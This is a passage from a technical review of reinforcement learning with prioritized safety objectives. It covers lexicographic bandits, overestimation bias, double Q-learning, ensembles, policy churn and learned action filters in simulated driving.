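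Their assumption is also stronger than it appears, because the proof applies it to values that depend on the current estimates for later steps. The best policy's action therefore has to rank first even while those estimates are wrong. For example, the assumption fails if the vehicle overestimates the danger of a junction on the safest route so much that another route looks safer. Bootstrapping often produces such errors, but the theorem assumes they do not occur.

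Few real tasks are exactly linear, so Xue and colleagues extend the result to models that are nearly linear. Each reward may differ from its linear prediction by up to ε, and the total difference in the next-state probabilities may also be up to ε. The designer widens the intervals to match, and the regret bound gains a term proportional to ε · d · H² · K. Because this term grows linearly with K, the bound on the average shortfall no longer shrinks to zero. In the task with two states and three actions, ε = 0.001 adds about 0.024 per episode to the bound for the first objective, ignoring constants and logarithms. With λ = 5, the figure for a third objective would be 31 times as large, about 0.74 out of a possible 2.

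The designer must also know ε, and the features must stay fixed throughout training. A neural network's features change as it learns, so this interval does not apply. Designers sometimes use the spread of an ensemble's estimates as a rough substitute.

The regret bound also allows no slack. It measures safety against the strict ranking, so safety regret increases in every episode where the vehicle slows down at the dry crosswalk instead of braking.

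Even a valid regret bound would not make training safe. The algorithm deliberately takes the most uncertain actions, including those with poor safety estimates. If the total safety shortfall is at most 1,000 over a million episodes, the vehicle may have 1,000 more collisions than the best policy, and most of them could come early. The bound does limit how many episodes can have a large expected shortfall on the first objective. No policy can beat the best one there, so the expected shortfall is never negative, and at most 10,000 episodes can have one of 0.1 or more. On lower-priority objectives, a policy can beat the benchmark by sacrificing safety, and those gains can offset losses from other episodes in the total.

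### Bandits and the problem of ties

Bandits with ranked objectives have only one state, so they involve no bootstrapping and show the effect of the filter alone. Hüyük and Tekin (2019), in *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit*, point out that data can never confirm a tie. If two arms are equally safe, their confidence intervals overlap however narrow they become, but they would also overlap for a long time if one arm were slightly less safe. The learner can find out which arm is better on the second objective, but it can never be certain that it was right to compare them on that objective.

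Their filter for learners with no prior knowledge links any two arms whose intervals overlap, and keeps every arm that a chain of links connects to the most promising one. This prevents the filter from separating arms that are truly tied, but a chain can reach very bad arms. At the dry crosswalk, the intervals for accelerating, keeping speed, slowing down and braking each overlap the next, so the filter keeps all four actions, although accelerating is clearly worse than braking. To limit this, the learner keeps trying the linked arms until all their intervals are narrow. Its regret over T rounds grows in proportion to T^(2/3), which is faster than √T. This regret counts a loss only on the first objective where the chosen arm falls short.

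Their experiments give a rare measurement of the harm from a loose filter. Two arms tied at 0.5 on the first objective and a third scored 0.4. Each test lasted 100,000 rounds, and Hüyük and Tekin averaged 100 runs. In one version, the learner stopped its extra exploration once every linked interval had a half-width below about 0.16, which was too wide to rule out the third arm. The results depended on how that arm did on the second objective, where the best arm scored 0.5:

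| Third arm's score on objective 2 | Share of rounds in which the learner chose it |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% |

The three tests were identical on the first objective, and the same arm was doubtful in each. The learner almost always chose this arm when the next objective favoured it and almost never otherwise. With a half-width of 0.05, just narrow enough to separate 0.4 from 0.5, the learner chose it 7 to 8 percent of the time in all three tests.

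A known threshold avoids the problem of ties. Hüyük and Tekin also study a learner that is given a level just below the best arm's true value for each objective. The learner keeps an arm unless the arm's average is surely below one of these levels, which is the permissive filter from the crosswalk table. They prove that the learner's expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs.

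*Beyond the Lower Bound* (Xue, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to schedule the elimination. The first finishes each objective before starting the next. It needs no widening and no λ, because a doubtful arm such as a₃ is eliminated before the second comparison. However, it requires the number of arms that truly tie on each objective to determine when to move on.

The second algorithm filters on all the objectives in every round. It uses the same widening as the linear algorithm and needs λ, but evidence from a lower objective can help remove an arm that is only slightly worse on a higher one. Suppose an arm is 0.01 worse than the best on safety and 0.5 worse on travel time. The bound on the number of tries needed to remove it is about 2,500 times smaller than the bound from safety alone when λ = 0, and about 625 times smaller when λ = 1. These bounds can be lower than the known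 minimum for single-objective learners because the learner has more information.

In simulations with three objectives and 10 to 30 arms, the second schedule needed the fewest samples. *Beyond the Lower Bound* attributes this to the lower objectives, where the gaps between arms were twice as large as on the first. But some arms in the test gain 0.2 on the second objective and lose 0.1 on the first, so λ must be at least 2. At λ = 2, the second band is five times as wide as the first, which outweighs the doubled gap. The proof therefore does not explain the measured advantage, which may come from using a smaller λ than the theory requires.

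## Experiments on overestimation bias, double estimators and ensembles

Wider bands and confidence intervals make a filter more tolerant of errors in the Q-estimates. Another approach is to reduce the errors, starting with the upward bias that arises when an agent takes the largest of several noisy estimates. Researchers have tested such corrections mostly on agents with a single reward and no filter, so the experiments show how each correction changes the estimates, but not whether a filter would then admit the right actions.

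### Early evidence of the bias

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015), Thrun and Schwartz first investigated overestimation bias in 1993. They assumed that the error in each action's estimated value is equally likely to take any value between −ε and ε. The learning target is then too high by up to γε(m − 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of actions and γ is the discount factor. With four actions and γ close to 1, this limit is about 0.6ε. Thrun and Schwartz attributed the errors to functions too inflexible to represent the true values, and gave examples in which the agent never finds the best policy.

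*Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, 2010) showed that random outcomes are enough to cause the bias, even when the agent stores its estimates in a table. Its simulated roulette player can place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all with an expected loss of 5.3 cents, or walk away. After 100,000 updates of every action with a learning rate of 1/n, Q-learning valued every bet between $22.63 and $22.67. A rate that falls more slowly, 1/n^0.8, reduced these values to about $9.60.

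Either main filtering rule would fail on the first set of estimates. With the true values, a tolerance band of 10 cents admits all 171 actions. With the learned values, it still admits every bet, because their errors are nearly equal, but it excludes walking away. Walking away ends the game, so its estimate involves no maximum and stays at zero, more than $22 below the estimates for the bets. An absolute threshold of zero should admit only walking away, but it would also admit every bet.

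### Separating the choice of an action from its value

Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, uses two tables of Q-estimates, here called X and Y:

1. The agent assigns each new experience at random to one of the tables.
2. If X receives it, the agent finds the action that X rates highest in the next state.
3. The agent looks up that action's value in Y and uses it in the learning target for X.
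4. If Y receives the experience, the tables swap roles.

An action often ranks highest in table X because its estimate there is too high. The tables learn from different experiences, so the same action's estimate in table Y is no more likely to be too high than too low. If all the actions are equally good, the target is correct on average.

If the actions' true values differ, X sometimes selects a worse action and Y values it correctly on average, which makes the target too low. Suppose the next state offers only braking, with a true safety value of 0.98, and slowing down, with 0.96. All the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. X's estimate is higher for slowing down about 24 percent of the time, so the target averages 0.98 − 0.24 × 0.02, or about 0.975. Ordinary Q-learning would average about 0.984, which is too high by nearly the same amount.

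This is close to the worst case for a double estimator with two actions. If each error has standard deviation σ, the double estimator's underestimation bias is at most 0.24σ, while the overestimation bias of an ordinary maximum reaches 0.56σ when the actions have equal true values.

The double estimator lowers bias but not variance. With four tied actions and normal errors, the largest of the four estimates has only about half the variance of a single estimate, and the double estimator loses this reduction because it uses a single estimate from the other table. Each table also learns from only half of the experience, although the agent can still use both tables to choose an action, as Van Hasselt did by averaging them.

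In his other experiment, an agent crosses a grid of nine squares, receives −12 or +10 at random for each step, and gets +5 at the goal. Over 10,000 runs, double Q-learning earned much better average rewards than Q-learning. But after 10,000 steps, its estimate for the starting square was not much closer to the true value of 0.36. Filtering actions by an absolute threshold requires accurate values, although an agent with one reward can choose well as long as it ranks its actions correctly.

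### Overestimation in neural networks

Van Hasselt and colleagues then trained DQN, a version of Q-learning that estimates values with a neural network, on 49 Atari games. The games are deterministic, so the environment adds no noise, but DQN still overestimated values in every game. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell as its estimates rose.

DQN already keeps a target network, a copy of the main network that it refreshes every 10,000 steps. Double DQN uses the main network to choose the next action and the target network to value it, and changes nothing else. This raised the median score from 93.5 to 114.7 percent, on a scale where random play scores 0 percent and a human player scores 100. When the games began from positions that a human expert had reached, the median rose from 47.5 to 88.4 percent.

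Double DQN scored higher than DQN in 30 games and lower in 18, and both scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. In Centipede, Double DQN scored half as much as DQN. DQN played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating values, so correcting the bias does not always change the policy.

Because the target network is an old copy of the main one, the two share many errors. Right after each refresh they are identical, so double DQN briefly becomes ordinary Q-learning. A tuned version that refreshed the copy every 30,000 steps and explored less reached a median score of 116.7 percent from the human starting positions.

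Van Hasselt and colleagues also produced the bias without any random outcomes. They gave ten actions the same true value in every state, fitted a separate curve for each action to exact values at a few states, and took the highest estimate in each state. This estimate was above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible curves matched all the given points but produced larger overestimates between them. A decaying learning rate made the final policies in Space Traders more consistent, but it only averages out random outcomes and does not remove errors from fitting the curves.

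### Ensembles that average, take a minimum or split the data

An ensemble trains several Q-estimates of the same quantity. Tan, Xie and Lian (2024), in *Adaptive Order Q-learning*, compare the main designs.

Averaged-DQN averages the value estimates from several earlier versions of the network for each action, then takes the maximum over actions. Averaging reduces the variance of the estimates and therefore the upward bias of their maximum. Some positive bias remains with a finite number of independent estimates. Successive versions of one network are not independent, so averaging them reduces noise less than averaging separate networks would.

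Maxmin Q-learning takes the lowest estimate of each action across several tables, then the highest of these across actions. Adding tables lowers the bias until it becomes negative. REDQ also takes a minimum, but over a random subset of the ensemble, two members by default. Tan and colleagues report that this gives lower variance but leaves a negative bias during most of training.

Ensemble bootstrapped Q-learning extends the double estimator to several tables and splits the experience among them. One table selects the next action, and the mean of the other tables' estimates gives that action's value. This mean has less variance than a single table's estimate, although each table receives less data. The bias is never positive, for the same reason as with two tables.

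The table shows the average error of a single learning target when four actions are equally good and γ = 1. It uses Thrun and Schwartz's assumption that errors are uniform between −ε and ε, and treats all Q-tables as independent and equally noisy.

| Value used for the next state | Average error |
|---|---|
| Highest estimate in one table | +0.60ε |
| Highest mean of four tables | about +0.30ε |
| Highest minimum of two tables | +0.19ε |
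| Highest minimum of three tables | −0.07ε |
| Highest minimum of four tables | −0.24ε |
| Chosen in one table, valued in others | 0 |

Under the same assumptions, averaging four tables cuts the variance of each action's estimate to a quarter, and taking their minimum cuts it to about a third. However, taking the minimum reduces the size of the bias only if the designer chooses the right number of tables. That number depends on how many actions are nearly equal, which varies from state to state.

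Bias can also help. In an example from Tan and colleagues, an agent chooses between two branches, each leading to a state with ten actions. If only the rewards in the better branch are noisy, overestimation helps by attracting the agent to it, while underestimation may drive the agent away. If only the worse branch is noisy, overestimation hurts and underestimation may help. A ranked filter faces the same difficulty, because pessimism helps it exclude a dangerous branch with noisy outcomes but can also make it exclude a safe one.

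Their own method keeps several tables, ranks their estimates from lowest to highest, and uses the estimate at a chosen position. Choosing the lowest gives Maxmin Q-learning. An adaptive version uses fewer tables as the agent gains experience and picks the estimate just below the ensemble's average. In the game Pixelcopter, a neural-network implementation of the adaptive version scored at least 19.49 percent higher than each method it was compared with.

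### The evidence in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not settled on one correction for overestimation bias. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) calls overestimation pervasive and returns to the original double estimator, using it in deep networks. It studies the effects of network design, how often the agent reuses stored experience, and how the agent samples it.

Xue, Kudenko and Khosla (2026), in *Towards unbiased action value estimation in reinforcement learning*, compared DQN on ten Atari games with alternatives including double DQN, Averaged-DQN and clipped double DQN, which uses the lower of two networks' values for the chosen action. In runs of 100,000 steps, averaged over 15 random seeds, each of these three improved on DQN in some games but none did so in all ten. In runs of one million steps, with six seeds, the best method in one game could do much worse in another. Averaged-DQN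 was also sensitive to how often it updated its target network, and no single setting worked well everywhere.

Their own method, DVQN, removes the maximum from the learning target. It learns a value V(s) for each state from the outcomes of the agent's actual behaviour and uses r + γ · V(s′) as the target for the Q-estimates. Two networks each learn Q-estimates, and the agent acts on the mean of the two. In the long runs, DVQN clearly led in five games and came close to the best method in the others. When the game images were not randomly shifted during training, however, Averaged-DQN beat DVQN in three games.

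When Xue, Kudenko and Khosla added 20 actions that do nothing to each game, DQN got much worse in eight of the ten games and failed to learn in four. DVQN stayed at about the same level in seven and lost at most 20 percent in the rest. They attribute this partly to faster learning, because one experience updates V(s) whichever action the agent took. The result therefore does not isolate the benefit of removing the bias.

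They also ran a table-based version, called QV-learning, on a nine-square grid like van Hasselt's. It found the best route within 4,000 steps, but its average Q-values stayed far from the correct ones because the learning rates had fallen too low to finish correcting them. The 2010 experiment had also produced a good policy with inaccurate values.

Using V(s) in a prioritized learner would let travel time influence the safety targets, as in SARSA, because V(s) depends on the actions the vehicle takes. Collisions during exploration would also lower V(s), even if the vehicle's preferred actions were safe.

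### Double Q-learning with ranked objectives

Skalse and colleagues combined the double estimator with a tolerance band in 2022. Each objective has two tables, so the vehicle needs four for safety and travel time. For objective i, the update of the first table is:

Qᵢˣ(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Qᵢˣ(s, a) + α · [ rᵢ + γ · Qᵢʸ(s′, a*) ]

Here a* is the action with the highest Qᵢˣ value among those in Aᵢ₋₁(s′), the actions that passed the higher-priority objectives. With probability one half, the agent instead updates the second table, with the roles reversed. The agent chooses which action to take by averaging each pair of tables and filtering on the averages. The paper does not specify whether the admissible set in the learning target also comes from these averages.

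The double version converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under the same five conditions as the single-table version. The proof again takes the objectives in order. Once the higher objectives have fixed the set of admissible actions, the agent learns the next objective exactly as in standard double Q-learning on a smaller task with only those actions. Both versions reach the same result in the limit, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer two tables. The weaker guarantee for wide tolerance bands does not cover the double version.

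Skalse and colleagues tested the double version only once in the main text, in an experiment that measured learning time. They generated random tasks with 256 or 512 states, four actions and different numbers of objectives, using 30 tasks for each setting, and added normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the rewards. They then recorded how many episodes passed before the average reward became stable. Across their algorithms, learning time grew more slowly than the number of objectives.

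An agent can earn a stable reward even if its filter permanently excludes a good action. Skalse and colleagues did not count how often the filter wrongly excluded or admitted actions in this test, and their safety experiments used the ordinary update. Their results therefore don't show whether the double estimator makes the filter more accurate.

### Why a smaller bias may not improve the filter

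Removing the bias helps most when the filter uses an absolute threshold. In the earlier crosswalk example, the bias from five later states, each with four equally safe actions, raised the estimate for keeping speed from 0.91 to about 0.96, above the threshold of 0.95. A double estimator would remove this error, because its target is correct on average when actions tie. The filter would then usually reject keeping speed, as it should.

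Double Q-learning helps the tolerance band less. A bias that all actions share doesn't affect which actions the band keeps, and the agent still calculates the cutoff from the highest of several noisy estimates. If four equally safe actions have errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the cutoff is about 0.01 too high on average, regardless of how the agent learned the estimates.

The band excludes tied actions less often when the differences between action estimates are less noisy, so it matters which estimates the filter uses. Suppose a single table holds plain averages of all outcomes, and a band of two standard deviations excludes one of two tied actions 16 percent of the time. If the agent splits the same outcomes between two tables and filters on only one of them, this rises to about 32 percent. Filtering on the average of both tables, as Skalse and colleagues do, brings it back to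 16 percent.

With a constant learning rate, the average of two tables is less noisy than one table. At α = 0.01, the estimated value of slowing down would fall below the absolute threshold about 15 percent of the time instead of 24 percent. But each table receives only half of the updates, so the average behaves much like a single table with half the learning rate. A designer could get the same reduction in noise from random outcomes by using one table and halving the rate.

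Larger ensembles can reduce noise further if their errors are independent. Averaging four independent tables, each as noisy as the single table above, would reduce the exclusion rate from 16 percent to about 0.5 percent. But each table would need its own outcomes. If all four learned from the same crossings, a lucky run would raise every estimate together and averaging would not help. Neural networks that learn from the same data can still differ because they start from different random weights. Averaging them reduces some of the approximation error but does not remove the error that comes from the shared data.

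An ensemble that takes a minimum can make an absolute threshold much too strict. Suppose ten states follow the crossing, each with four equally safe actions and errors of up to 0.02. With four tables, the minimum makes each target about 0.0047 too low, which adds up to about 0.047 over ten states. The estimate for braking falls from 0.98 to about 0.93, so no action reaches the threshold of 0.95 and the filter falls back to the strict maximum. The vehicle is probably safer than under an optimistic estimate, but it loses the flexibility the threshold was meant to provide.

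A tolerance band cancels this shift only if the shift is the same for every action. It often differs, because taking the minimum lowers an estimate most where the tables disagree, usually where the agent has little data. A vehicle that rarely brakes may therefore underrate braking more than it underrates the faster actions, which makes the band too permissive.

### Disagreement as a measure of uncertainty

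With neural networks, designers can use an ensemble to set the width of a confidence-based filter. For each action, the filter takes the mean estimate and adds or subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's spread, which is the standard deviation of its estimates.

The spread measures how much the estimates differ from one another, which may be much less than their distance from the true value. The two Q-networks in DVQN learn from the same target. If that target is 0.05 too high, both networks move towards the same wrong value and their disagreement shrinks, so the filter would treat that value as nearly certain. The same would happen in any ensemble trained on a shared target.

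The standard deviation calculated from a small ensemble is also noisy. With five independent estimates and normal errors, it is less than 43 percent of the true value about one time in 20. A vehicle that checks many actions in many states would often underestimate the spread this badly, and the next objective would favour the fast actions among those affected.

The random tasks of Skalse and colleagues would allow a direct test, because researchers who generate each task themselves can calculate the true Q-values and the correct admissible set in every state. They could train one table, two tables and several kinds of ensemble for the same number of steps, then count the wrongful exclusions, wrongful admissions and changes in the set. Including a single table with a lower learning rate would show whether an ensemble does more than smooth the estimates.

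## Experiments on how fast greedy choices change in neural networks

When an agent stores its Q-estimates in a table, each update changes only one entry. Most practical tasks have too many states for a table, so the agent uses function approximation, which calculates the estimates from a smaller set of adjustable weights, as a neural network does. Because the states share these weights, an update in one state also changes the estimates in others. For example, an update made on an empty road may cause the vehicle to start braking at the crosswalk.

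### Endless switching without noise

Gordon's *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* explains how an agent can keep switching policies while its estimates stay bounded. Gordon had described this behaviour, which he called chattering, in a 1996 report on SARSA. The estimates in his proof are a linear function of the weights.

As long as the policy stays the same, the updates pull the weights towards one point. A different policy visits different states, so the updates then pull the weights towards a different point. The number of policies is finite, so all these points lie within a bounded region. The weights must end up in a bounded region too, though they may never settle at a single point.

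Suppose the vehicle has one weight w, and it slows down when w is positive and brakes when w is negative. Its experience moves w towards −1 while it slows down and towards +1 while it brakes. Starting from 0.5, w falls until it passes zero, the vehicle begins to brake, and w rises again. With a decaying learning rate, the steps shrink and w converges to zero, but the vehicle keeps switching because zero is the boundary between the two policies. Decay stopped the chatter in Space Traders by averaging out random outcomes, but the outcomes in this example are not random.

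Gordon considers his bound too loose to be a practical guarantee. In *On the Chattering of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*, Zhang, Laroche and Tachet des Combes later studied a version of SARSA that keeps the weights inside a fixed ball. They showed how fast it converges to a bounded region, which is much smaller than the ball if the rewards are not too large. Neither result applies to prioritized Q-learning, because Q-learning's weights can grow without limit even when the estimates are linear.

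### How often the preferred action changes

*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measures policy churn in deep networks, which is the share of states whose highest-valued action changes after one update. The researchers compared an agent's main and target networks on a batch of stored states at moments when the target network was exactly one update behind.

Across 15 Atari games, each update changed the preferred action in about 9 percent of states for double DQN and about 6 percent for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. An agent like DQN makes about ten million updates, so its preferred action changes around a million times in the average state. Schaul and colleagues had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the preferred action in 10 percent of states. Their median answer was 1,000 updates, but in these experiments it took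 about one.

Much of this switching does not improve the policy. In Pong, the preferred action still changed in about 5 percent of states per update after the score had stopped rising. In most games, R2D2's policy after 100 updates differed from the starting policy in 20 to 60 percent of states, only slightly more than after 20 updates. That would happen if the same group of states kept switching back and forth.

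Schaul and colleagues tested several possible causes:

| Suspected cause | Test | Effect on churn |
|---|---|---|
| Several actions do the same thing | Add redundant actions | Little change |
| Small action gaps | Use a learning rule that enlarges the gaps | Much lower |
| The agent's own data keep changing | Collect all data with a fixed policy | Still high |
| Bootstrapped targets keep moving | Train on the returns actually received | Still high |
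| Deep, nonlinear network | Train only the last layer | Much lower |

They conclude that churn needs both a nonlinear network, in which any update can affect every state, and noisy updates. They doubt that the chattering Gordon described explains it, because their networks should be able to represent the true values well, and larger networks mostly churned more.

Catch is a small enough game that they could also calculate the true values and see where the switching took place. Once the agent played perfectly, most of the remaining switches were in states where the best actions tied, and switches became steadily rarer where the choice mattered. Switching between tied actions is harmless with one objective. With ranked objectives, travel time should decide between equally safe actions, but an unstable safety ranking can prevent that.

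### From preferred actions to admissible sets

None of these experiments measured admissible sets. With zero tolerance, the set contains only the action with the highest estimate, barring exact ties, so a change in the preferred action replaces the whole set, and the measured churn rates would apply directly to the filter. The same applies to an absolute threshold in states where no action reaches it.

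With a tolerance band, the preferred action can change more often or less often than the set. If the estimates for braking and slowing down swap order but stay within 0.03 of each other, the preferred action changes and the set does not. If the estimate for slowing down falls from 0.96 to 0.94 while braking stays at 0.98, the preferred action is the same but slowing down drops out of the set. A churn rate of 9 percent is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often the set changes.

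Networks also change how long an action stays wrongly excluded. In Space Traders, an excluded action could stay out until training ended because the agent gathered no new data on it. In a network, training on other states changes the excluded action's estimate, so the action may return without any new evidence that it is safe.

If a single network estimates both safety and travel time, training on travel time also changes the safety estimates because they share weights. Under the tabular update rules, a lower-priority objective could not affect a higher-priority one in this way. Separate networks would prevent this interference, although each network would still churn.

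### Exploration that the designer does not control

Schaul and colleagues argue that churn helps agents explore. Double DQN normally takes a random action 1 percent of the time. When they removed these random actions after the start of training, Double DQN still learned well in many games. When they instead had the agent act with the target network, which changed only every 7,500 updates, performance fell in some games. With both changes, performance collapsed in most games. R2D2 depended more on random actions, and without them exploration seemed to suffer in half the games.

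Agents don't need all this churn. Acting with a copy that the agent refreshed about every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit.

Schaul and colleagues expect churn to favour actions with nearly the best estimates, which could make it safer than random exploration when some actions are deadly. A safety filter weakens this protection, because if churn lifts several doubtful actions over the safety threshold, the vehicle takes the fastest of them, even if its safety estimate barely passes. A designer can lower the rate of random actions or restrict them to the admissible set, but churn in the safety estimates changes which actions are in that set.

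The vehicle could filter actions with a copy of the safety network that it refreshes every 1,000 updates. The set of allowed actions in each state would then stay fixed between refreshes. But each refresh could change the set in many states at once, and if the vehicle copied the network while it wrongly allowed an unsafe action, the filter would keep allowing that action until the next refresh, even if the vehicle had collisions in the meantime.

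### How churn feeds on itself

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, approximate how far an update moves an estimate outside the training batch. If the agent trains on action a in state s, the estimate for another pair (s̄, ā) changes by about

α · k · δ

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the agent's error at (s, a), its learning target minus its current estimate. The number k measures how strongly the two estimates depend on the same weights. In a table, k is zero for any two different entries. Suppose α · k is 0.06 for an empty road and the crosswalk. When the vehicle lowers an estimate on the empty road that was 0.2 too high, its estimate for slowing down at the crosswalk also falls by 0.012, from 0.96 to 0.948, which is below the absolute threshold of 0.95.

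Such shifts build up because the next update uses the altered estimates. A shift can change which action the agent prefers in the next state and how highly it values that action. This changes the learning target, which moves the weights again. Tang and Berseth call this cycle the chain effect. In MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, double DQN's preferred action differed in more than 20 percent of states between networks up to 20 updates apart.

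Their method, CHAIN, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · average of [ Q_now(s̄, ā) − Q_previous(s̄, ā) ]²

The average runs over a second batch of stored experience, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty compares the current network with the previous one because the next one, which would be the ideal comparison, doesn't exist yet. In Breakout, the penalty considerably reduced both changes in the estimates and switches in the preferred actions. Double DQN also scored higher with the penalty across the MinAtar games, most clearly in Asterix and Seaquest.

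Penalizing changes in the value estimates helped some algorithms more than others. For an agent trained on fixed datasets, the penalty raised the average score in five of six maze tasks, from 54 to 72 in the best case, though several gains were smaller than the standard errors. The penalty helped only slightly for TD3 and SAC, which train a separate network to choose actions. Tang and Berseth suspect that the target networks in these algorithms already limit the churn in the values.

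A penalty on change could also suppress useful learning about safety. After a collision at one crosswalk, the value estimates for similar crosswalks should fall, but the penalty would limit that drop. Tang and Berseth acknowledge that they don't yet understand how churn helps or harms generalization.

### Slower learning and its price

According to the formula, halving the learning rate should roughly halve the shift from one update. Tang and Berseth compared slower and faster settings over six runs each, using double DQN in Asterix and Freeway and TD3 in two simulated walking tasks. The table gives the average final scores.

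| Setting | Asterix | Freeway | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 15.05 | 49.21 | 4,059 | 3,069 |
| Half the learning rate | 19.26 | 55.83 | 2,775 | 2,409 |
| A tenth of the learning rate | 16.20 | 49.20 | 1,314 | 1,024 |
| Target network updates five times slower | 11.36 | 50.76 | 3,170 | 3,375 |
| Target network updates five times faster | 18.26 | 54.33 | 4,057 | 2,743 |

Tang and Berseth conclude that slower learning cannot solve churn. The table supports a weaker claim, because it reports scores, not churn, and halving the learning rate improved both double DQN results. Schaul and colleagues did measure churn as the learning rate decayed. In Catch, churn was lower after they reduced the rate tenfold during training, and in preliminary Atari tests with another type of agent, churn fell to zero along with the rate. Slower learning therefore seems to steady an agent's choices,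 but in the walking tasks, halving the rate lowered scores by between a fifth and a third.

### Larger action gaps

Schaul and colleagues enlarged the action gaps in their tests with a rule called Advantage Learning, which artificially lowers the estimates of every action except the best, so that small errors are less likely to change which action ranks first. Churn fell substantially in the five games they tested. The agent still learned without random actions, and it outperformed the ordinary double Q-learning agent under the same conditions.

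However, a filter works correctly only if the gaps between action values are the right size. If the rule doubled every gap at the dry crosswalk, the estimate for slowing down would fall from 0.96 to 0.94. Both the absolute threshold of 0.95 and the tolerance band of 0.03 would then exclude slowing down, and the vehicle would brake.

The designer could double the band to 0.06. Slowing down would then be 0.02 inside the edge instead of 0.01, which makes the filter steadier as long as the noise doesn't double too. An absolute threshold is harder to adjust, because the right change depends on the best action's value. The threshold would have to fall to 0.92 at the crosswalk, where the best value is 0.98, and to 0.90 on a road where it is 1.00. Larger gaps are safest for the last objective, because no filter uses its estimates. They only have to rank the remaining actions correctly.

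### Consistency between training runs

Two recent papers study a related problem: separate training runs of the same algorithm produce different policies. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) make the agent choose more randomly where its estimates are uncertain. The agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where a higher temperature T makes the choice more even. They prove that two runs' policies diverge in a state by at most 2κ, on a standard measure, if T is at least Δ/κ, where Δ is the largest difference between the runs' estimates in that state and κ is a constant.

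An agent in training has no access to other runs, so the method uses the disagreement between two networks within a single run. Across 18 control tasks, it reduced the divergence between runs by a factor of up to about 100 and the variance in scores by around half.

Applying this to a safety objective would be dangerous. Suppose two runs' safety estimates differ by up to 0.02 and κ is 0.1, so T is 0.2. With the dry-road safety values, the vehicle would accelerate about 13 percent of the time. The runs would behave alike partly because they took unsafe actions more often.

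In a small chain task, *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found 168 different policies in 500 runs when the agent always chose greedily. Raising an action threshold from 0 to 0.03 reduced the number to 12. This suggests that tolerating small value differences makes the final policy more repeatable, but the result doesn't measure how greedy choices change within a run.

### Averages that match no real outcome

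Value function interference can mislead an agent even in a deterministic task. In the earlier example from Vamplew and colleagues, the agent goes wrong because it alternates between two equally good continuations and learns the average of their reward vectors. Neither more data nor an ensemble can correct this, because the average is accurate for an agent that keeps alternating.

Vamplew and colleagues tested whether a fixed rule for breaking ties would help. They ran 100 trials of 500 episodes for each combination of learning rate and amount of exploration. Always choosing the lower-numbered of two tied actions led to the wrong final policy in 1,493 fewer trials than choosing at random, a difference of almost 30 percent of all trials. The best first action also had the lower number, which might have helped this rule by accident. Always choosing the higher-numbered action still prevented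 1,385 failures, so most of the improvement came from consistency.

Some settings still failed in most or all trials, and more exploration made failure common over a wider range of learning rates. Breaking ties consistently doesn't help if the environment produces the different reward vectors at random. For that case, Vamplew and colleagues suggest learning the distribution of reward vectors instead of the average.

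A neural network's estimates almost never tie exactly, so a tie-breaking rule would rarely apply. Churn can cause the alternation without a tie. Suppose slowing down at the crosswalk is missing from the admissible set in 24 percent of updates, as in the earlier calculation, but always returns within a few updates. The travel-time target one second before the crosswalk then jumps between −26 and −31 too quickly for the estimate to follow, so the estimate stays near −27.2. If another road takes 27 seconds, the vehicle will choose it, although the crosswalk route would take 26 seconds if the filter consistently allowed slowing down.

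## Value-based filters in driving, control and safety tasks

Most of the evidence so far comes from tabular methods, proofs and agents with a single reward. A few studies have tested learned filters on simulated cars, carts and grid worlds, using learned estimates to determine which actions remain available for the next objective. None of these studies counted how often the filter wrongly removed or kept an action, so filter errors show up only indirectly, in collisions, rule violations and lost reward.

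### Driving through an intersection

Li and Czarnecki trained a simulated car to drive through the intersection of a major and a minor road in random traffic. The car had seven levels of acceleration and braking and could change lanes left or right. Its objectives, in order of priority, were to make only valid lane changes, stay safe, follow the traffic rules, and drive comfortably and fast. Hand-written rules handled lane changes and comfort, so only the safety and traffic-rule filters depended on learned estimates. Both used a tolerance band of 0.2 during training. The safety reward was roughly −1 for each step in which the car collided, or was less than three seconds from a collision and getting closer, and 0 otherwise.

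They rejected the clipped values of 1998 partly because clipping makes the estimates too low when outcomes are random. Suppose the vehicle at the dry crosswalk gets −1 for a collision and 0 for a safe crossing, with an absolute threshold of −0.05. Slowing down has a true value of −0.04 and should pass. But if the agent clips every sampled target, a safe crossing counts as −0.05 instead of 0, while a collision still counts as −1. The estimate for slowing down settles at 0.96 × (−0.05) + 0.04 × (−1) = −0.088, so the filter excludes it however much data the agent collects. Braking settles at −0.069 and also fails, so the rule falls back to the strict maximum.

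Clipping also leaves almost no room for network error. The target for a safe action in a safe state stays correct only if the network underestimates the best value in the next state by at most (1 − 1/γ) · C, where C is the negative threshold. For a threshold of −0.05 and a discount factor of 0.99, this margin is about 0.0005.

The band of 0.2 is very wide for some decisions. Under the traffic-rule objective, the car loses 0.02 for each step in which it has the right of way and fails to proceed. Waiting one more step is therefore always well inside the band, and the filter would let the car wait forever. The accumulated slack does no harm here because the last objective happens to favour accelerating, which is the right action and gets the car moving.

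Li and Czarnecki compared a car that learned from one weighted reward with two versions that ranked the objectives. They tested each on 1,000 random episodes. Failures to yield include episodes that ran out of time.

| Agent | Collisions | Failures to yield | Turns from the wrong lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weighted reward | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Ranked objectives | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Ranked objectives, separate estimate for each nearby car | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
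| The same agent on an unfamiliar ring road | 3.5% | 0.4% | Not reported |

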